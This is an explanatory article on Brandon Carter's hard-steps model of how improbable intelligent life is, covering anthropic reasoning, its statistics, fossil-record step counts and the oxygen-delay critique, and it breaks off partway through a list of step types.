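# Brandon Carter's hard-steps model: what the timing of human evolution says about how hard intelligence is

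## What did Carter find puzzling about when humans appeared, and what did he conclude?

The hard-steps model is a statistical argument about how likely intelligent life is to evolve on a planet like the Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983, after noting that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life. He inferred that human evolution had to pass at least one step so improbable that most planets like ours never complete it before their star's stable life ends. If he was right, intelligent life is very rare. Physicists, economists and Earth scientists have since revised the model's numbers, and some researchers dispute the model itself. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that no step was improbable.

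Carter first presented the argument at the end of a long day at a Royal Society meeting in London, to an audience that included Stephen Hawking and Steven Weinberg. The cosmologist Paul Davies recalls in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) that Carter ran many minutes over time and showed incomprehensible slides. The printed version is much easier to follow.

### The bias that comes from being an observer

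Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, begins with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. The thieves may be mainly mice or almost entirely rats, and both theories look equally plausible. Someone sets a trap and catches a mouse. But the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, which a rat would hardly ever set off, so unless mice were very scarce, the first catch was going to be a mouse under either theory. The catch therefore doesn't favour either one. This is a selection effect, in which the method of collecting evidence lets only some of it through.

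An observation selection effect is the same kind of bias, caused by the observer instead of the trap. Observers can only see the world from places and times where observers exist. Life on Earth, for example, isn't evidence that life is common on habitable planets, because the first planet any species examines is its own, and that planet has life whether life is common or rare. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be evidence that life is common.

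Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, imagines asking every intelligent species, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all answer yes, but we would learn nothing about how easily it evolves, because the planets where it failed to evolve have nobody to reply. Our existence does count against theories that imply observers probably wouldn't have arisen anywhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) quantify this limit in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. If the universe has N suitable planets, our existence supports a chance of observers arising on each planet above roughly 1/N, but tells us very little about how far above. With a million planets, the chance would be above about one in a million.

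The anthropic principle is the rule that we should allow for this bias. Carter named it in 1974, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, and stated its weak form, which is that what we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. The strong form concerns the constants of physics and the universe as a whole. Carter defended it with less conviction, and the hard-steps argument does not need it. He later regretted the word "anthropic", since the principle would apply just as well to any extraterrestrial civilisation, and suggested "self-selection principle" instead.

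The principle had already explained one coincidence of timescales. In 1937 Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in the natural units of physics, roughly matches a power of the number that measures gravity's strength. He proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages, so that the match always holds. Robert Dicke answered in 1961 that observers like us could hardly live at any other time, because stars first had to burn out to supply the medium-weight elements in living bodies, and few stars will still be shining much later. Observers should therefore expect to see the match under ordinary physics. *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (Carter, 2004) reports that subsequent work has gone rather conclusively against Dirac's prediction.

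### Two times that should have nothing to do with each other

In 1983 Carter pointed out a coincidence between two lengths of time. The first is the time evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation. Carter printed this as 4 billion years, to within a few tens of percent, while Mills and colleagues use 5 billion, roughly the age of the Earth. The argument works equally well with either. The second is the Sun's main-sequence life, the phase of steady hydrogen burning, which lasts about 10 billion years. Carter took this phase as the habitable window, the total time, past and future, during which the planet can support such evolution. If T is the length of this window and t, the arrival time, is the time from its opening to the appearance of observers, then t is about half of T.

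Carter found it puzzling that the time evolution took to produce humans is within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime. Stars burn slowly because gravity is weak, while evolution is slow, in Carter's account, because living systems are so complex. Neither process sets the pace of the other, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million. Carter thought their agreement was far more striking than the coincidence that had impressed Dirac, which was a match only in order of magnitude.

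To explain it he brought in a third time, which nobody can measure: the average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely. This is the intrinsic time. Biology was in no position to calculate it. Carter did estimate how fast natural selection can work when it pushes steadily in one direction in a large population. The number of generations is roughly

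(1/s) × ln I,

where s is the breeding advantage of the favoured variants and I is the amount of genetic information in bits. With an advantage of 1% and ln I of about 20, the answer is 2,000 generations, which for humans is well under 100,000 years. Evolution on Earth therefore took tens of thousands of times longer than steady selection towards humans would have required. There was of course no such steady selection. Organisms adapt to whatever pays at the moment, in surroundings that keep changing, and a change that intelligence needs may have to wait a very long time for circumstances that happen to favour it. How long, on average, is anyone's guess.

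Three cases remain. If the intrinsic time is much shorter than the Sun's life, observers should usually appear while their star is still young. Humans did not, and Carter found it hard to think of any reason why we should have arrived so much later than the normal time. He thought the evidence ruled out this case rather convincingly.

The dates are consistent with an intrinsic time about equal to the Sun's lifetime. Carter set this possibility aside before looking at the dates, because the intrinsic time could have fallen anywhere across many powers of ten, and it would be a coincidence for it to be so close to the lifetime of a star. He would reconsider it only if convincing evidence turned up against both alternatives.

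If the intrinsic time is much longer than the Sun's life, most planets never produce observers before their star fails. Observers appear only on the few planets where evolution goes much faster than usual. They must find that their arrival time t is less than T, but they should expect it to be comparable with T, because a much earlier arrival would take even rarer luck. Bostrom points out that without this selection effect, our date would have counted against a very long intrinsic time as heavily as against a very short one.

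### An example with one random step

Suppose the evolution of intelligence depends on one random step, which has the same chance of happening in every million years until it happens. Its rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time, and its average waiting time is 1/λ. The probability that the step has not happened by time t is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

If observers take 0.1 billion years to evolve on average, the chance that a planet still has none after 4.5 billion years is e<sup>−45</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Almost every such planet would have observers long before then, so our late appearance would be extremely unlikely.

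Now let the average wait be 1,000 billion years. Only about 1% of planets complete the step within 10 billion years. For those that do, the probability density of the arrival time is

λe<sup>−λt</sup> / (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>),

an expression that Brewer and colleagues also discuss, for the date at which life itself began. With so small a rate the curve is almost flat: it drops by only 1% between the opening of the window and its close. Arrivals spread almost evenly over the 10 billion years, and a planet whose observers appear after 4.5 billion is entirely ordinary among the successes.

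The same formulas give the results for other average waits, with a window of 10 billion years throughout:

| Average wait (billion years) | Planets that succeed within the window | Share of the successes that come after 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 3 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 55% |

The date when humans appeared is strong evidence against the short waits at the top of the table, but it hardly helps us choose among the rest. A wait of 10 billion years fits the date about as well as a wait of 1,000 billion, so the case against the middle row has to rest on Carter's prior judgement that such a match between the wait and the window is implausible. And since the last two rows give the same arrival times, we can't tell from the date how improbable the step was. The typical wait could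 be a hundred times longer than the window, or a hundred thousand times longer.

Carter's general model sorts the required steps on the way to intelligence by this comparison of times. An easy step is almost sure to happen well within the habitable window, while a hard step has an average waiting time much longer than the window. (In 1983 he called hard steps "critical" and set the threshold a little lower.) Whether a step is easy or hard depends on the time available as well as on the step itself. Carter (2007) illustrates this with dice in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but a dozen throws give only about a one in four chance, which makes them hard in the sense of being against the odds.

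The 1983 paper uses eyes, wings and wheels to illustrate how quickly different traits might evolve. Even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere, so eyes should evolve quickly. Rudimentary wings are usually a burden, and only a few lineages have evolved wings. As far as Carter knew, no organism had ever evolved a freely turning wheel, which suggests that the average wait for one is at least comparable with the whole history of life and probably much longer. Wings and wheels don't count as hard steps, however long they take to evolve, because intelligence doesn't require them.

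### How many improbable steps, and which

Carter concluded that human evolution had passed at least one step that was very unlikely in the time available, and perhaps a second, but probably no more. The lower limit follows from the three cases, because observers would have appeared early if every required step had been easy. The upper limit follows because several hard steps would usually take up most of the available time, but we appeared with about half of the Sun's life still to run.

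Carter had expected many more hard steps. The fossil record seems to show a steady series of major innovations, and some, such as the placenta, look improbable. The number could be larger if the Earth became uninhabitable long before the Sun failed, because humans would then have arrived nearer the end of the available time than they seemed to. Carter preferred to keep the small number. His best guess was that many of the famous innovations were improbable but unnecessary, since other routes would also have led to civilisation. He saw no obvious reason why civilisation could not have arisen among egg-laying animals.

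Carter suggested the origin of the genetic code (the system by which genes specify proteins) and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as examples of the one or two remaining steps, but he did not try to prove that either was hard. Both are still under discussion, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines the genetic code together with symbolic language.

If even one hard step took, on average, more than 10 billion times the length of the window, that alone would be enough to make our civilisation the only one in the galaxy. Carter did not think such a long wait implausible. He described the evidence for a long intrinsic time as "rather strong", but granted that an argument from probabilities could not be conclusive.

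### What the argument assumes

Four premises carry the reasoning from the date to the conclusion.

- The two timescales are unrelated. Whatever sets the pace of evolution has nothing directly to do with whatever sets the lifetime of the Sun. Otherwise a match between them would need no special explanation.

- The intrinsic time could be almost anything. In Bayesian terms, which Bostrom makes explicit, the argument starts from a very broad prior: before looking at the date, it spreads belief over a huge range of possible values, so that only a small share falls near 10 billion years. Someone with independent grounds for expecting a value in that region would have no reason to dismiss the middle case.

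- Nothing held evolution up. Carter excluded a short intrinsic time because he knew of no cause that could have delayed observers by billions of years. A slow change in the Earth's environment would be such a cause, if it happened.

- We may reason as if we were random observers. In a large enough universe nearly every evolutionary history takes place somewhere, some fast and some slow, so the bare fact that observers somewhere arrived at the halfway point tells us almost nothing. To get further, one has to ask what share of observers would find themselves with a date like ours, and treat that share as the probability of our finding it. Bostrom calls this rule the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): one should reason as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist in some chosen class. Carter's 2004 talk states the anthropic principle in much the same way, as an equal weighting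 over all observers comparable with ourselves, extraterrestrials included. Sampling civilisations instead of individuals would give the same answer here, provided that every civilisation has the same number of members.

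## How does the model turn dates into a number of hard steps?

The more hard steps a planet has to pass, the later in its habitable window the last of them tends to happen. The date when observers appear is therefore a clue to the number of steps, and Carter used this relation in 1983 to estimate that there were one or two.

### From one step to several

A hard step with rate λ<sub>1</sub> has a chance of about λ<sub>1</sub>t of happening by time t, provided that this chance is small. Suppose that a second hard step, with rate λ<sub>2</sub>, can happen only after the first. If the first happens at time s, the second has t − s left, and its chance of happening in that time is about λ<sub>2</sub>(t − s). Adding up over every possible value of s gives λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>t<sup>2</sup>/2. Each further step brings in its own rate and one more power of t, so the chance of completing n hard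 steps in order by time t is close to

λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × t<sup>n</sup> / n!

The division by n! is there because n events can fall in n! different orders, and only one of those orders works.

Now take only the planets that finish within the window T. The share of them that had already finished by time t is the expression above divided by the same expression with T in place of t. The rates cancel, and so does n!, which leaves

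(t/T)<sup>n</sup>.

With one hard step, arrivals are spread evenly over the window, but with four, half of them come in the last 16%. For n hard steps in a window of length T, the average arrival time is nT/(n+1).

The earlier steps follow a similar rule. On planets that succeed, the dates of the n hard steps behave like n dates picked at random from the window and then sorted. They cut the window into n + 1 stretches, all with the same average length, T/(n+1). The r-th step therefore happens at rT/(n+1) on average, and the average time left after the last step is T/(n+1). The full probability density for the date of the r-th step is

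[n! / ((r−1)! (n−r)!)] × t<sup>r−1</sup> (T − t)<sup>n−r</sup> / T<sup>n</sup>.

The version of the formula in Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* has t − T where it should have T − t, which would make some of the probabilities negative. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) has the correct version.

### Five locks in an hour

It seems odd that a step with an average wait of a trillion years should take no longer, on the planets that pass it, than a step with an average wait of 20 billion. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explained it with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. Nearly every attempt fails, and only about one in 10,000 gets through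 all five locks in time. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in those rare successes:

| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, yet both take about a quarter of an hour, because attempts that take much longer on either one run out of time and drop out of the sample. About a quarter of an hour is also left at the end.

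Hanson's result does not depend on the locks' exact behaviour. His blog post *New Hard Steps Results* describes how the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps that grow steadily more likely with time, and to branching histories in which several routes compete at each stage.

The locks also show why an early origin of life doesn't prove that life starts easily. Suppose life's origin was the first of five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years. On planets that end up with observers, life would start after 0.9 billion years on average, even if its typical wait was a trillion years, and it would start within the first 0.4 billion years on 31% of them. If life usually starts within about 0.1 billion years, the chance of seeing it by 0.4 billion is 98%. An early start therefore favours an easy origin by a factor of only about three, which is far too little to persuade anyone with strong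 reasons to think life starts rarely.

### Time elapsed divided by time left

If our own arrival was about average for a planet with n hard steps, then t = nT/(n+1), and rearranging gives

n ≈ t / (T − t).

The number of hard steps is roughly the time elapsed divided by the time left. Carter's original figures, about 5 billion years for each, give one step. With 4.5 billion years elapsed, the estimate is 4.5 steps if 1 billion years are left and about 2.4 if 1.9 billion are left.

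These are only best fits. The formula (t/T)<sup>n</sup> also gives the share of successful planets on which observers arrive at least as early in the window as we did:

| Hard steps | 5 billion years left | 1.9 billion years left | 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 70% | 82% |
| 2 | 22% | 49% | 67% |
| 4 | 5% | 24% | 45% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 8% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

The first column shows why Carter stopped at two hard steps. If 5 billion years remain, seven hard steps would make us implausibly early. If only 1.1 billion years remain, about one success in five would come as early as ours even with seven steps, because (4.5/5.6)<sup>7</sup> is 22%.

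The count therefore depends heavily on how long the Earth will stay habitable, and climate models have changed estimates of that a good deal. The Sun brightens as it ages, which warms the Earth. Warmth speeds up silicate weathering, the reaction in which rock takes carbon dioxide out of the air, so carbon dioxide eventually falls too low for plants to survive. James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated in 1982 that land plants had only about 0.1 billion years left. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to 0.9 billion in 1992, and most estimates over the next three decades fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion.

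Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that land plants could survive for up to another 1.86 billion years. They drew on recent evidence that weathering responds less to temperature than earlier models assumed. In their simulations, plants grow less as carbon dioxide falls, so their roots release less of it into the soil and weathering slows. Carbon dioxide in the air then falls more slowly, and for a time rises, so plants eventually die of heat rather than starvation. Graham and colleagues also assumed that plants could live at up to 65°C, instead of the 50°C limit in earlier models, because one grass in geothermal soil stays healthy through weeks of daily exposure to such heat with the help of a virus-infected fungus.

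They divided 4.4 billion years by 1.86 billion and got two or three hard steps. They also pointed out that if life was the first of only two hard steps, a start within the first 79 million years of habitability would be surprising at the usual 5% level. The evidence allows a delay of anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8 billion years, so we can't yet tell whether life started that early.

The longer lifetime is also uncertain. The model treats the planet as a single average point and holds cloud cover fixed. Graham and colleagues get lifetimes from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years across the weathering behaviours they tested, and they note that one recent study supports the strong temperature response behind the older estimates. More detailed climate models put the runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate, between 1.1 billion and more than 2.2 billion years away. Mills and colleagues use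 a remaining lifetime of 1.0 ± 0.5 billion years and start the window between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago. These ranges alone allow a best fit of about 2.6 to 9 hard steps.

### Matching the steps to the fossil record

The number of hard steps can also be estimated from their spacing. If the steps left traces in the rocks, the gaps between them should be roughly equal to each other and to the habitable time remaining. Hanson tried this in 1998 and found about five periods between major changes. The longest, at 2 billion years, separated the first signs of life from the first large complex cells. But those cells appear in the record just as oxygen was building up in the air, and Hanson suspected that a lack of oxygen had delayed them. After adjusting for this and other complications, he guessed that there were seven to nine hard steps, with a typical gap of 0.3 billion years. That implied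 about 0.3 billion years of habitability left, but later climate models allow roughly three to six times as much.

Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of East Anglia, extended the analysis in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008) by deriving the probability distribution for each step. He assumed that each hard step could happen only after the one before it and that all other evolution was fast by comparison. His window ran from 4 billion years ago, after the heaviest asteroid bombardment, to 1 billion years from now. The date of our arrival then gives a best guess of n = 4, and Watson thought n was below 10.

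He took his candidates from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's list of major evolutionary transitions, which are changes in how living things store and pass on information. Seven looked difficult enough. The first three are molecules enclosed in compartments, then chromosomes, then the genetic code, which together lead to simple bacteria-like cells. The other four are eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sex, bodies with specialised cells, and language.

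Seven hard steps fit the dates poorly. In a window of 5 billion years, they should come about 0.6 billion years apart, so the third step, simple cells, should take nearly 2 billion years. Simple cells had appeared after about 0.5 billion. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, repeated the comparison with slightly different dates and found only a 3% chance of the third step coming so soon. Treating the origin of simple cells as one hard step leaves five steps, and the chance of each happening by its actual date is then between 27% and 70%, about what one would expect. McCabe and Lucas could keep all seven only by assuming that the steps could begin about 6 billion years ago, before the Earth existed.

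Watson also considered another set of candidates, the great reorganisations of the Earth's chemical cycles, such as those of carbon and oxygen. He suggested that two boundaries between geological eons might mark hard steps. The first, between the Archean and the Proterozoic, was about 2.5 billion years ago. The second, between the Proterozoic and the Phanerozoic, was a little over half a billion years ago, when animal fossils became abundant. He concluded that complex life must be much less common than bacteria, and intelligence less common still.

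The Space.com article *Intelligence* reports Watson's upper limits as 10% for each step and less than 0.01% for intelligent life over 4 billion years. The second figure comes from multiplying four chances of 10%. The 10% cannot come from the dates, because the rates cancelled out of the arrival times. It nearly restates the definition of a hard step, and the real chances could be lower by any amount. Watson called the model "deliberately simplified enough that the math can be solved analytically."

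Carter revised his own count at about the same time. He put the window at about 6 billion years, which allowed four to eight hard steps, and he thought six fitted the fossil record best. For the middle four, he adopted the great transitions that the palaeontologist William Schopf had identified between the origin of life and the arrival of humans, which were 0.6 to 1.3 billion years apart. The first step was the origin of life, perhaps on Mars, where conditions may have been better at first. Meteorites could then have carried microbes to Earth. If life instead began quickly and easily on Earth, he counted five hard steps.

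The main lists overlap a good deal, though they differ in both steps and dates (in billions of years ago):

| Candidate step | Hanson | Carter | McCabe and Lucas | Lingam and Loeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.0 | too early to date | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Photosynthesising bacteria | | 3.5 | | |
| Eukaryotes | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Sex | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | |
| Plastids (which let plant cells photosynthesise) | | | | 1.5 |
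| Complex multicellular life | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Humans, language or civilisation | now | now | now | now |

### A test that is hard to fail

The model's predictions are too imprecise for agreement with the fossil record to be impressive. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 0.9 billion years and the standard deviation of each step's date is between 0.8 and 1.0 billion years, so a step can easily fall on the date expected for its neighbour. Carter accepted that the scatter was at least as large as the spacing and warned against taking the best fit too seriously.

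Researchers also choose the candidate steps from a long list of important events, already knowing the dates. Lingam and Loeb offer two lists of five. The first, shown above, follows a revised version of the Maynard Smith and Szathmáry scheme. For the second, they looked for important transitions about 0.9 billion years apart, the spacing that five hard steps would produce. A list built this way can hardly be evidence for even spacing. The second list includes photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which they date to 2.7 billion years ago from estimates running from 3.8 to 1.9 billion. Carter had placed photosynthesising bacteria at 3.5 billion. The two dates for this step differ by 0.8 billion years, which is nearly as large as the spacing the test is supposed to detect.

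Our arrival date alone does little to narrow down the number of hard steps. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) calculates how probable each number of hard steps is, given a single success at 80% of the available time. The density of arrivals at that point is proportional to n × 0.8<sup>n−1</sup>, which is highest for four or five steps and about half as high for one step or 12. Even 12 steps would pass the 5% test that Graham and colleagues applied to the origin of life, since 9% of successes would come as early as ours if 1 billion years are left.

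The two gaps that ought to be most informative also imply different numbers of steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) singles out the time remaining, about 1.1 billion years, and the time life took to appear, about 0.4 billion. In the paper's window of 5.4 billion years, the first suggests about four hard steps and the second about 12. Gaps this variable can differ by a factor of three by chance, but a larger difference would be a problem. Hanson raised this problem in the blog post *Fewer Harder Steps*, after one set of calculations gave the Earth another 1.75 or 3.25 billion years. The longer figure is about ten times the few hundred million years life took to appear, and he found it hard to believe that the two times came from the same distribution.

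Catastrophes would make dates an even less reliable guide to the number of steps. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add disasters that can undo a completed step. Hard steps may then come quickly or in clusters, so a count that relies on even spacing can be too low.

Longer climate estimates of Earth's habitable future have weakened even the case for five or six hard steps over two. Carter wrote that two steps would be more likely if Earth had 2 billion or more habitable years left, with the origin of eukaryotes as the first step. The upper estimate from Graham and colleagues comes close to that.

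The number of hard steps also depends on the starting date. Until about a billion years ago, the air held too little oxygen for large animals. If some outside cause kept oxygen low, the window for intelligence opened only then, and with 1 billion years behind us and 1 billion ahead, the count falls back to one or two. Carter thought it more plausible that life itself had raised the oxygen level, by burying carbon that would otherwise have recombined with the oxygen, so he kept the earlier starting date.

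## Was our late arrival luck, or did the Earth have to change first?

Carter took our late arrival as a sign of luck because he knew of nothing that could have delayed observers for billions of years. If a slow rise in oxygen delayed them, evolution may have needed no luck. Since 1983, statisticians have made the case for luck more precise, as Earth scientists have with the case for delay.

### What the dates say about each step

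Carter and Watson assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with a fixed list of steps and uses their dates to estimate the average wait for each one. The four steps on its main list are the origin of life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence.

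They started with a log-uniform prior, which gives every power of ten the same share of belief. The average wait for each step could be anything from 10<sup>−14</sup> billion years, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then worked out how well each combination of waits fits the fossil dates. If the steps have rates λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>n</sub> and took times t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>, the probability density is

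λ<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × λ<sub>n</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub></sup>,

divided by the chance that all n steps happen within the habitable window. The division corrects for the observation selection effect.

A case with two steps shows what this correction does. Suppose life appears after 0.4 billion years and intelligence 3.8 billion years later, in a window of 5.2 billion years, and both steps have the same average wait:

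| Average wait for each step (billion years) | Chance of completing both in time | Fit to the dates (extremely slow steps = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 8 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 1 | 97% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.00 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.00 |

As with a single step, the dates rule out short waits but can't distinguish between very long ones. As the waits grow, the probability density of the dates approaches n!/T<sup>n</sup>, which doesn't depend on the waits. The relative probabilities of very long waits therefore come from the prior alone.

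With all four steps, the weight on a chance of success above 1% falls from 0.18 to 0.0003 once the dates are taken into account. Much of this pessimism comes from the prior, which already put 82% of its weight on a chance below 1%. It did so because ten of the 24 powers of ten it covers lie above a billion years and all four steps have to succeed.

The result also depends on the longest wait that the prior allows. With three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that a cap of 40 billion years would leave 10% of the weight on a chance of success above 10%, and a cap of about 6 billion years would leave half the weight there. They thought such low caps unreasonable, since some steps may need a rare combination of parts. If a step needs N parts that can each be in one of two states, and only one combination works, the rate falls as 2<sup>−N</sup>, so 33 parts multiply the wait by almost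 10<sup>10</sup>. This assumes a blind search, but natural selection can shorten a search enormously when the intermediate stages are useful.

The published figures also seem to contain a mistake. With two steps and no wait above 10<sup>10</sup> billion years, the chance of success can't be much below 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>, as the last row of the table shows. Yet the paper puts 32% of the weight for this case below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Its figures for the prior are correct only if the thresholds are powers of e (about 2.7) instead of powers of 10. The "1%" threshold would then be e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14%, and "1 in 10<sup>12</sup>" would be about 1 in 160,000. On that reading, the weight on a better than 1% chance with four steps is between 0.0003 and 0.014. That is still very low, but the most extreme odds in the paper have much less support. The figures for the caps seem to have the same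 problem, so a cap of 40 billion years is less pessimistic than it looks.

A different prior gives a much weaker conclusion. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, objected that a log-uniform prior requires someone to choose its limits. He instead put his prior on f, the share of reruns of Earth's history in which a step would succeed, and made it proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). This favours values near 0 and 1 but needs no cap on the waiting time. His model has two steps, life and then intelligence, and gives odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again. Brewer and colleagues likewise call our late arrival weak evidence that intelligence is slow to evolve. Nearly everyone agrees that the dates exclude a fast route to intelligence in a constant environment. How strongly they also suggest that intelligence is "exceptionally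 rare" depends mostly on the prior.

Another problem with generalizing from Earth to other planets is that eukaryotes, sex and human language all arose in our own branch of life, and intelligence elsewhere might take a different route. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if a much easier route existed, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. That reply works only if we are typical observers. Even if our steps are accidents of one lineage, that wouldn't show that intelligence is common, since we know of no other route that has worked.

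### Life's early start

The origin of life is the step with the best evidence for being easy. In Kipping's model, if intelligence is slow to evolve, the odds that life starts quickly rather than slowly are

T / (2t<sub>L</sub>),

where t<sub>L</sub> is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. If intelligence is faster, the odds are higher. He got about 3 to 1 from undisputed microfossils and 9 to 1 from disputed carbon in a zircon crystal 4.1 billion years old.

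Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, raised the odds in favor of life starting quickly to 13 to 1, after geneticists dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. The odds exceed 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence, however long the biosphere has left. Kipping warns that the new date may be wrong and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

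The 2 in the formula is the number of slow steps when life is one of them. As with Hanson's locks, more hard steps after life make an early start less surprising. With four of them, the same dates give odds between 5 to 1 and 6 to 1. If life is easy, the rest of Carter's argument still holds, because the later steps can be the improbable ones.

### Why a likely event can look unique

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. They examine five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each looks like an evolutionary singularity, an innovation that evolved only once. Biologists often take this as a sign that an innovation is improbable, but Mills and colleagues give three other explanations.

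Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations that apparently happened only once are more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, which gives the evidence of any repeats longer to disappear. An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily a repeat could be lost. Plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that one of their ancestors took in over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium around 100 million years ago, but only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.

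The first lineage to evolve an ability may also prevent others from evolving it. Once cyanobacteria were producing oxygen efficiently, a new lineage that did so less efficiently would have had little chance of competing with them. However, bacteria evolved ways to get energy from light at least twice, using two different pigments. The two systems have complementary strengths, which may be why neither replaced the other.

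A successful innovation may destroy the conditions it came from. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started. Photosynthesis then added oxygen to the air, so life could no longer start in the same way, even if it had started easily the first time.

These explanations weaken the evidence for hard steps, but they don't show that any step was easy. To show that, we need evidence that a step happened repeatedly, as multicellular life did, with more than 40 separate origins. No one has found a second, independent line of eukaryotes. Carter argued from the date of our arrival, not from the uniqueness of any step, so anyone who thinks that every step was easy also has to explain why we took so long.

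### Waiting for oxygen

The explanation that Mills and colleagues offer is that the Earth had to change first. Each innovation needed conditions that the young planet lacked, and it followed once those conditions arrived. Oxygen is their main example:

| Innovation | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air reached that level |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
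| Multicellular animals | perhaps 0.1–1% | disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | reliably from about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Industry based on burning fuel | about 88% | about the same time as for humans |

The figure for humans comes from the highest permanent settlements. By this estimate, people could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. If the window for intelligence opened 0.4 billion years ago and will stay open for another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. The time elapsed is then only 0.4 times the time left, so the date of our arrival gives no reason to suspect a hard step after the rise of oxygen.

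Oxygen explains the earlier steps less well. Eukaryotes appeared several hundred million years after the air held enough oxygen for them. By some estimates, there was also enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. Life and photosynthesis both began without oxygen in the air, so something else must have determined when they began. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis could not begin until the oceans cooled. Some chemical evidence puts the early seas above 70°C, about the upper limit for cyanobacteria, but many climate models put them between 0 and 40°C.

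Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the oxygen explanation in 2021. Their model assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose, which they dated to 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. Under these assumptions, fast rates fitted the dates much better. But over 60% of the weight was still on rates that give intelligent life less than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance. That threshold may need the same correction as before. The short waits after oxygen rose favour easy steps, but the prior still allows enormous waits, and a quick success can't rule them out.

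Frequent disasters can also explain a burst of innovation after a long pause. In the catastrophe model of Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, a planet gets past a step exposed to such disasters only if the next step follows before a disaster undoes it. On successful planets, even very improbable steps can therefore come close together. If disasters hit complex life hardest, the steps also come faster towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall think that the growth of complexity over the last 500 million years could include hard steps that earlier counts missed.

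### Does a slow Earth explain the coincidence, or move it?

Hanson's blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* (updated in February 2025) replies to Mills and colleagues by distinguishing four kinds of step:

- An enabling step waits for some outside condition to change.
- A delay step takes a roughly fixed time.
- A "try-try" step is a repeated search with a constant chance of success, and it counts as hard if the average wait is long enough.
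- A "try-once" step gives a planet a single chance, for example to form with the right mass.

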